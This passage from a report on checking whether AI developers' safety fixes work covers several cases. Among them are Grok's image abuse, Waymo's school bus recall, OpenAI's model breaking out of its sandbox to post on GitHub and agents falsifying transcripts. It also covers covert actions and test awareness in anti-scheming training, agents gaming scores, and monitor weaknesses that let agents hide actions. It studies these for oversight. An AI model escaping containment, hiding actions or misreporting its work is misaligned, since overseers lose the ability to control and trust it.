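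The compliance rate dropped from 82% to 67%, but a gap that large would occur roughly one time in ten even if nothing had changed. X and xAI did not answer when the reporters asked whether they had altered the system between the two batches. xAI replied only with "Legacy Media Lies", which it sent repeatedly.

X's fix had some effect. The reporters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing images in such large numbers, and the announcement had mainly covered public posts. But the chatbot could still produce the same kind of images. The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused every time. This comparison was useful because it shows that the requests were not unusually hard to recognise.

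Another variant concerned who was in the picture. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test by a reporter at The Verge, who found that Grok still readily removed the clothes from photographs of him in the app, on X and on a website that required no account. He was one man testing photographs of himself, so this is weak evidence about how Grok treated women. But six of the nine Reuters reporters were men, and their results might look different if they had counted men and women separately. A verifier who varies a test should record results for each variant, because the developer cannot see from the total alone where the fix stops working.

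### Waymo's school bus recall

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, driverless cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove past them while children were getting on or off.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes moved because its software determined that it was in the bus's way. The feature had been harmless until an update to another part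 of the software, which illustrates why a verifier should repeat tests after every update, even one that seems unrelated to the failure.

Waymo's engineers found the problem in October and wrote a fix. After what the company called "successful validation", it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, and that it refused Texas authorities' requests to suspend service in school districts.

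The Austin school district kept its own count using cameras on its buses. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one, the car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet been updated, since the rollout took until 17 November.

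That explanation cannot account for the later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives dates for four more, three in December and one on 12 January 2026. By late January the total in Austin had reached at least two dozen, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

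The case on 12 January had a different cause, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car correctly stopped for the bus, then asked a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise it, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on with the stop arms still out. Waymo's software correction may have been working as intended. This case would have met a closure criterion such as "the car no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of waiting", but not "the car does not pass a stopped school bus". Outcomes are therefore better criteria than mechanisms, although a verifier will want to test the mechanism too.

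Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week, that none of the events had led to a collision, and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The NTSB's account gives some support to the comparison with human drivers, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. However, a school district police official told FOX 7 that about 98% of people who received one violation that semester did not receive a second. That figure is a poor basis for comparing people with Waymo, because one piece of software drives the whole fleet and meets far more buses than any person does. A fair comparison would need violations per encounter for both.

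Peña's figure suggests how an honest validation could have missed the remaining faults. If Waymo's cars fail in one in 5,000 encounters and meet several thousand buses a week, violations will keep appearing every week or two, but a test of 1,000 encounters would find none about 82% of the time.

In November 2026, almost a year after the rollout, the regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

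Citations are a weak measure of whether violations have stopped. The first known event, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation; Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Schools also close in the summer, so the cars had fewer chances to fail. Waymo's monitoring records, along with the number of stopped buses its cars have met since March, would be much better evidence.

### How a held-out test wears out

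If a developer can tune a fix to the reported examples, an obvious answer is to test it on examples the developer has never seen. There is some experimental evidence that this matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that act as researchers and try to correct ten faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards).

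For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It could then try again. The researchers had another benchmark that the agents never saw. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, so agents could not succeed by making the model useless.

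The leading methods improved the model on the unseen benchmark for all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains did not generalise. Retraining a model on one kind of reported failure, as a developer might, is much like improving it on a single benchmark.

A held-out test works well once, but each use reveals a little information about the scenarios, which makes later results less reliable. Suppose a verifier has 100 held-out scenarios, and a developer submits 20 versions of a fix, each of which would behave well 90% of the time. By chance, the best of the 20 will typically score about 95%. If the developer releases that version and reports that score, it overstates the fix's performance by about five points. The test becomes unreliable faster if the verifier reveals which scenarios failed,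 because the developer can then train on them.

Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, and acknowledge that this made it part of the selection process. For the final check they used Petri, which they had not used to choose anything in that experiment. Petri is a tool that stages conversations of several turns and tries to provoke bad behaviour in them. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

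Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 attempts by the agents and judged 39 to be cheating. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and one of these reruns reached the top three. A developer can do the same thing unintentionally by making a trivial change after every failed retest and asking for another. If a bad fix has a 5% chance of passing each retest, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The verifier should therefore agree beforehand on the number of attempts and record all of them, including the failures.

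As precautions, a verifier can keep several sealed test sets and open a new one for each round, report only an overall result until the last round ends, and move used scenarios into the developer's ordinary test collection, where they still help catch old faults that return. This costs money because someone has to keep writing realistic scenarios, and automated fixing will probably raise the cost. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault at about $4 an hour in model usage, and a developer working at that pace could use up a human verifier's sealed tests within a week.

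Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours producing training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which brought the checkpoint's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time the agent was improving the Petri score directly, so the result is weaker evidence of safe behaviour than the small models' Petri results. Because curing one fault can worsen another, the researchers measured all ten faults together and rejected any change that made one significantly worse, a method other retests could copy. They did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which many frontier models go through.

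A more basic objection to relying on benchmarks comes from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving the developer confident in a model that is not safe. Chen and colleagues largely accept this, and limit their claims to faults that existing tests can measure. Many real incidents involve faults that no existing test measures at first, because nobody thought to test for the behaviour until it happened.

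### Models that recognise a test

Better scenarios and larger samples do not help if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, clearly shows how such detection complicates the evidence for a fix.

The researchers wanted to reduce "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against deception before acting. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

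This is a strong result by the standards of the previous pages, with a measured baseline, unfamiliar tests and a roughly thirtyfold reduction. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models behaving better when they think they are being evaluated.

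If a retrained model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, an overall misbehaviour rate of 0.4% would mean that it misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises 95% of tests, the figure is 8%. These recognition rates are invented, and the true effect could be much smaller. But testers cannot tell from the overall rate which case applies, and running ten times as many trials would only give them a more precise estimate of that same rate.

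Tests can also overstate the failure rate. OpenAI's models that were prone to metagaming behaved better in real use than in tests, so a verifier cannot assume that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one and add a margin.

A better approach is to measure awareness as part of the retest. The verifier can read the model's reasoning in each trial and compare the failure rate in trials where it mentions a test with the rate in trials where it does not. The verifier can also check whether the fix has made the model more suspicious. In their work on Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected training data that increased evaluation awareness, which seems a sensible rule for any retraining. Neither check is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Realistic tests reduce the problem, and the most realistic material a developer has is the record of its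 models' ordinary work.

### Tests made from incidents

OpenAI used such records in the summer of 2026 to decide whether it could bring back a model it had withdrawn. It had given some staff access to the model, which could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. In one case, the model's instructions were to post its results only on Slack, while the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. None of OpenAI's existing tests had caught this kind of persistence, and the company paused access.

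OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which it had been bad at. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session. According to OpenAI, improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Most retests don't establish that link, so the result is valuable if true, but OpenAI gives no figures for it.

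To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small number of past tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and that those they missed were all low severity. Some of OpenAI's low-severity examples are debatable. In one, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and did no damage only because the command timed out. An outside verifier might well have rated that as more severe, because the command may run next time. OpenAI does not mention any outside verifier or say how many tasks it replayed.

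OpenAI restored limited access to the model and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since then. The rule of three could give an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention per task, but only if we knew how many tasks the model had done. The bound would be 1% after 300 long tasks and 0.01% after 30,000. OpenAI's statement also covers only what it noticed in one deployment. Agents in its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face the week before the report.

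### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures would be so serious that even 1 in 1,000 tasks is far too often. At that rate, a developer whose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day would see about 100 failures daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. Nobody is going to run that many trials of tasks that last hours or days, and the developer would have replaced the model before the trials finished.

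Verifiers can show that a failure rate is very low with far fewer trials if they test the safeguards separately. Suppose a serious failure occurs only when the model attempts something dangerous and the containment around it fails to stop the attempt. If the model makes no dangerous attempts in 3,000 trials, that puts its rate of attempts below 1 in 1,000. An outside team can test the containment without waiting for the model to misbehave, by staging 300 attempts of its own. If the containment stops all of them, that puts its failure rate below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two bounds gives a combined rate below 1 in 100,000, with at least 90% confidence, since each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. Testing the whole system at once would have taken about 300,000 trials without a failure to reach that rate.

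The multiplication is valid only if the containment works as well against the model's real attempts as against the staged ones. It may not, because situations that cause a model to make mistakes can also make those mistakes harder to catch. For example, a Waymo car asked a human remote assistant for help when it was uncertain, and the assistant got it wrong. If those moments are harder than average for people too, testing the assistants on randomly chosen traffic scenes would overestimate how much protection they provide. A verifier should therefore include the cases in which the model actually failed or hesitated, and use the safeguard's failure rate in those cases for the calculation.

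## What a verifier needs to see inside the company

Showing that a fix is complete nearly always requires access to something the public does not have, and what is needed depends on the kind of fix. For example, an outside team cannot test whether a model can break out of a sandbox if the team has no access to that sandbox, and it cannot measure how often a model used to fail if the developer no longer makes the old version available.

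### Matching the evidence to the fix

| Corrective action | Essential evidence | Also useful | What could mislead a verifier without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Internal checkpoints from before and after; the retraining data and scoring code | Public model; incident records | The model may have memorised the test scenarios, and without the old checkpoint there is no baseline |
| Add a filter | The public model, and the same model with the filter off | Filter logs | Refusals look like a safer model when only the filter has changed |
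| Improve monitoring | Monitoring logs; a list of all running jobs; incident records | The monitor's code; interviews with staff who receive alerts | An empty alert log looks like good behaviour, but a monitor that misses everything also produces one |
| Tighten containment | Live network settings; the code that creates sandboxes; permission to attack them | Records of earlier escapes | A design document describes what engineers meant to build |
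| Change a procedure | Timed records of alerts and decisions; private interviews with staff | Mock incidents | A written rule looks the same whether or not anyone follows it |
| Withdraw the model | Access and usage records for every copy of the weights | Interviews with the teams that used it | The public service closes while copies keep running inside the company |

A verifier needs to be able to switch safeguards off. Suppose a model gave out weapons instructions, and the developer both retrained it and added a filter. A verifier using the public service would see only refusals and could not tell which change produced them. If only the filter is blocking the instructions, the failure will return whenever an employee or a favoured customer uses the model without it. Even the least demanding kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe includes the ability to turn off such filters.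 There is also precedent for access to unreleased versions. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

Interviews matter most for checking procedures. If OpenAI's responders let the hacking test continue after the June alert because they thought the agents' behaviour was harmless, better training might help. If they were reluctant to delay an important evaluation, a rule that pauses the work automatically would help more. A verifier could ask them why, and would probably get a franker answer without their manager in the room. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

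A verifier also has to know that the model under test is the one people are using. Brundage and colleagues suggest building a statistical signature of each model from its outputs and comparing the signatures. Without such a check, a developer could submit a repaired checkpoint in good faith while an older one kept running elsewhere.

Access is of little use to a verifier who doesn't have time to test the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access to the model, information about it and time to work on it as separate needs, and warn that evaluators often get too little of all three. If a task takes an agent five hours, 3,000 trials take 15,000 hours of running time. A verifier who can run 100 agents at once would need more than six days to run the trials, plus time to read the transcripts.

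Documents can be enough to show that a developer's case is weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of the small sample and the wording of a staff survey. METR could find those flaws by reading, but even if the argument had been sound, reading it would not have told METR whether the underlying figures were true.

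### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify. The levels differ partly in how much access auditors have to the model. With black-box access, they can only send requests and read the outputs. White-box access also gives them the weights and internal computations, and grey-box access falls in between.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
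|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of one system; written company statements; interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; past incidents and decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
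| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; internal safety communications; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

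The levels apply to whole companies, but they can be adapted fairly easily to a single fix, such as OpenAI's promise to keep high-risk agents off the internet. An AAL-1 auditor could report that the company has such a rule and that a senior engineer explained how it works. An AAL-2 auditor could also inspect a sample of sandboxes and read the records of earlier escapes. An AAL-3 auditor would see every change to the settings as it happened, for years. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out a hidden set of computers where the rule did not apply.

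Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began quickly. AAL-2 is probably enough for most fixes, because the usual worry is that a company has been careless or hasty, which an AAL-2 audit can detect.

A verifier checking an AI agent's behaviour needs tamper-evident logs even if the company is honest, because agents can falsify their own transcripts, as OpenAI's did. The framework, however, reserves such logs for AAL-4, where the auditor suspects the company of cheating.

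### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to admit embedded evaluators as a first step, according to Clubic. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would also admit evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes independent outside assessment.

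Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and METR study whether AI models behave dangerously. Transluce examines how well developers' tests work, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, or working out what a model is doing from its internal computations. The commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's terms at length.

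| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Unclear |
| Systems covered | Internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, intervention records and monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Selected models, and the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training | Training runs, through the models' internals |
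| Contact with employees | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague on alignment risk | Approved staff; conversations with others go through OpenAI first | Unclear | Approved researchers | Unclear |
| Publication | No company veto; redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | Findings, but none about models for internal use only | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
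| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons; internal Slack | Other training runs; internal Slack | Models and documents outside the agreed selection; internal Slack | Internal Slack |

Anthropic's terms are more generous, at least for METR. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the contact with staff resembles AAL-3, but METR does not have full white-box access because model architecture is excluded. Apollo's arrangement is close to AAL-2 for the claims it covers, and six weeks at Transluce's level of access is nearer to AAL-1.

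Anthropic gives its newer partners much less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate tier of evaluators who will see more and can publish without approval, and has said it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review. The public would find it hard to rely on a check of a fix done under SecureBio's current terms, since a company could approve only favourable results.

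### Whether anyone will check past fixes

None of these agreements, as the companies and evaluators have described them, specifically requires checking earlier corrective actions. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest. METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, so it could investigate whether Anthropic has corrected the faulty test environments that Anthropic disclosed in July and August. But the announced terms don't require it to, and six people will have many other things to look at.

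At OpenAI, several of the assessments touch on fixes from the company's August plan. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about training bears directly on OpenAI's promise to stop rewarding agents for cheating. Apollo will also see the records of how staff intervened in training, which a verifier would need to check that part of the plan. But Apollo could conclude that recent training gave models no bad incentives without establishing which of the August changes OpenAI had made, or whether those changes were the reason.

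METR's study of a large reinforcement learning run could produce good evidence about the same fix. If agents in the new run still probe systems outside their tasks, the changes to training have not worked well enough. METR can set its own priorities within the run and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. If METR finds no such probing, the result would be harder to interpret without comparable access to the earlier runs, in which probing grew more common.

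Transluce could show whether OpenAI's alignment tests can detect a recurring fault. But it will review only the tests that come after training, while OpenAI promised in August to test alignment throughout development. Goodfire's work is closer to helping fix faults than to verifying fixes, because OpenAI's own researchers will use its findings to make improvements.

Containment is the largest omission from the four announced scopes. None of them includes testing the new network isolation or timing the response to alerts, even though OpenAI's promises about isolation and pausing work are among the easiest to state as checkable claims.

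Monitoring is further along. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the stress test that METR and Redwood ran from 21 July to 11 August. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Retesting should be fairly easy, since the evaluators already know the attacks. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors, which would be a good time to retest the patches, but they haven't settled its scope.

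### Did OpenAI keep its September pledge?

Critics of OpenAI's agreements argue that the company did not deliver what it promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Employees who raise a problem informally often do so there, so this is a serious gap for anyone trying to find out how a fix works in practice.

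According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI can often approve each member of an evaluator's team. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR wanted evaluators of unreleased models to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

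OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That appears to be true of Apollo and METR, and a first round of limited projects is a reasonable way to start, but it is hard to describe any of the four as employee-like access.

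Anthropic restricts conversations by naming topics that are off limits, whereas OpenAI keeps a list of approved people. Restricting topics is much better for checking fixes. An approved list drawn from OpenAI's leadership would have left out the people who knew about the agents' message board. Those people could still approach Apollo under OpenAI's terms, but OpenAI would have to know about the conversation before it became substantive.

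### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may also wonder what happens to colleagues who talk to evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI accused the three of handling sensitive information outside approved procedures, including by passing material to an external safety organisation.

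The researchers disputed this in public statements and an open letter on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

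OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces in full. They wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the letter described, but they did not say what the breach was, because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They also repeated the commitment to embedded assessors.

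Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot discuss, and the researchers may be right that it would not have acted against people who caused it less trouble. Either way, employees now have reason to worry about telling an evaluator that a fix is failing. Clear written rules about what staff may share would help, and so would a way to contact evaluators without the company's knowledge. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected whistleblowing channels for the highest levels of assurance, but a verifier could use them for much more modest checks.

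All three researchers later criticised the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were already negotiating over small improvements in access.

### How much can six people cover?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a cybersecurity firm, doubts that even a team with excellent access could do the job. He argues in Global Security Mag that six researchers with employee-level access would spend most of their time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports, and would miss whatever they couldn't get to. He would rather have METR at Anthropic than not, but calls the arrangement a pilot. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another cybersecurity firm, was much more enthusiastic and called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

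Krell is right about auditing a whole laboratory, but six people could answer a narrower question, such as whether a particular fix works. The three investigators at OpenAI in August had at most 18 working days on site between them. Six people working for four months, as Apollo plans, would have about 500, enough to attack a sandbox repeatedly, plant mock incidents and interview everyone involved in a response.

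The volume of records still makes it hard to determine how far a fault extends. Six people each reading 50 transcripts per working day would need more than 6,000 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic scanned for its own incidents. A random sample would not help much either. Finding no incidents in 3,000 transcripts would put the rate below 1 in 1,000, but there could still be nearly 481,000 incidents in the full set.

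A verifier therefore needs to run automated searches over the full collection of transcripts and check how well those searches work. One way to check is to hide invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the searches find. This requires direct access to the company's data systems, which the August investigators did not have. If a developer hands over only the results of its own search, the verifier has to trust that search, which is the part of the work most likely to go wrong.

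### Why companies withhold things

Companies have good reasons for some limits on verifiers' access. A frontier developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, which would fit on portable storage, and a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Outside testing can also go wrong without an attack. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that weaknesses in the test set-ups at two external testing partners had let its models act beyond the intended boundaries.

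Customer data belongs to people who never agreed to let an auditor read it. Legal privilege protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers, and in the United States, sharing them with an outsider can end that protection. If a company has its lawyers run an incident investigation, the verifier may be unable to see the best account of the root cause. An agreement should therefore require the company to supply the underlying facts separately, even if the legal advice stays private.

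Trade secrets are the hardest case because they are often relevant to safety. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Architecture may matter little for checking a network setting, but it could matter a great deal if the fix depends on reading a model's chain of thought and the developer has changed how much of its reasoning the model writes out.

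### Devices that make access less risky

The simplest protection against leaks is to have verifiers work on company hardware. During the summer stress test, the two evaluators used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. METR's team at Anthropic also has company computers. But a company can usually see what people do on its machines, so a verifier who writes held-out tests or keeps notes from private interviews on a company laptop may be showing them to the developer.

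Brundage and colleagues want test environments that also stop the company from observing or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system on secure hardware, but only with small models that were not in production. Until such systems can handle frontier models, an evaluator could keep interview notes on its own devices and bring sealed tests into the company only when ready to run them.

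Information barriers deal with the fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, up to material that only a small group inside METR can see. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. But if METR's teams at Anthropic and OpenAI found the same fault in both companies, the barriers might keep both teams from realising that it was widespread. Agreeing in advance which kinds of fault the teams may report to each other would reduce this risk without revealing how either company builds its models.

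Software can sometimes replace direct access to customer data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied roughly 250,000 conversations through a tool that protects users' privacy. A verifier could use something similar to measure whether a fault still appears in ordinary use. It would provide weaker evidence about rare failures, which someone usually needs to check by reading the exact words.

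### Redactions and what reaches the public

Publication terms have improved over 2026, but they were poor to begin with. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could remove its non-public information from the report, and could withdraw silently at any point before approving that information's use. METR mentioned only the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions, including which redactions it challenged.

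Silent withdrawal would be especially damaging when a verifier is checking fixes. Suppose four companies submit fixes, two of the fixes fail, and those two companies leave before publication. The public would see two successes out of two. A company should be able to leave a voluntary programme, but the verifier should be free to say that the company left and at what stage.

The terms for the stress test of OpenAI's monitoring also restricted disclosure. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future. Reuters reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

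Anthropic's eventual agreement with METR is much better on this point because it lets METR describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the contents. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. A heavily redacted report on a fix can still be useful if it states which closure criteria the developer met and whether any redaction hides a failure.

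Apollo's terms also include formal attestation, a company statement confirming what an employee told the evaluators. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumour and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. If an engineer says that colleagues ignored three severe alerts last month, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and Apollo would need other evidence, such as the alert logs, to publish the claim.

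If OpenAI declines, Apollo can at least report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would go further. They want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In the case of the three ignored alerts, Apollo would treat the new alert procedure as unproven until OpenAI produced the logs.

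## External auditors and who chooses and pays them

An evaluator who treats a company's refusal as evidence against it may not be invited back. External auditors in most industries face the same problem. The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, decides whether to renew the contract, and may buy other services from the same firm. This can affect the result even if nobody is corrupt, because checking a fix involves many judgement calls, and an auditor who wants to keep a client can make each of them in the client's favour.

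Suppose a developer claims that its agents no longer delete files without permission, and an auditor sees two deletions in 1,000 trials. Each link between them could soften the finding:

- **Selection.** The developer may have picked an auditor with a reputation for treating a few failures as noise. It then needs to apply no pressure at all, because the auditor sincerely holds that view.
- **Payment.** The fee covers 1,000 trials, and the developer declines to pay for an investigation of the two deletions. The auditor reports them without knowing what caused them.
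- **Renewal.** The auditor hopes to check the next fix too, and writes "substantially corrected, with rare edge cases" instead of "not corrected".
- **Other business.** The auditor's firm also earns money by installing the developer's agents at banks, which would not like to read about deleted files.

An auditor can earn more from selling a client other services than from the audit. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts. The $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a crucial client for the Houston office, whose partners ran the audit. Even when a client provides little of a large firm's revenue, the people auditing it may depend on keeping it.

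### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these links matter comes from audits of factory pollution. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, plants with a high potential to pollute must have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, putting 233 in the new system and leaving 240 in the old one.

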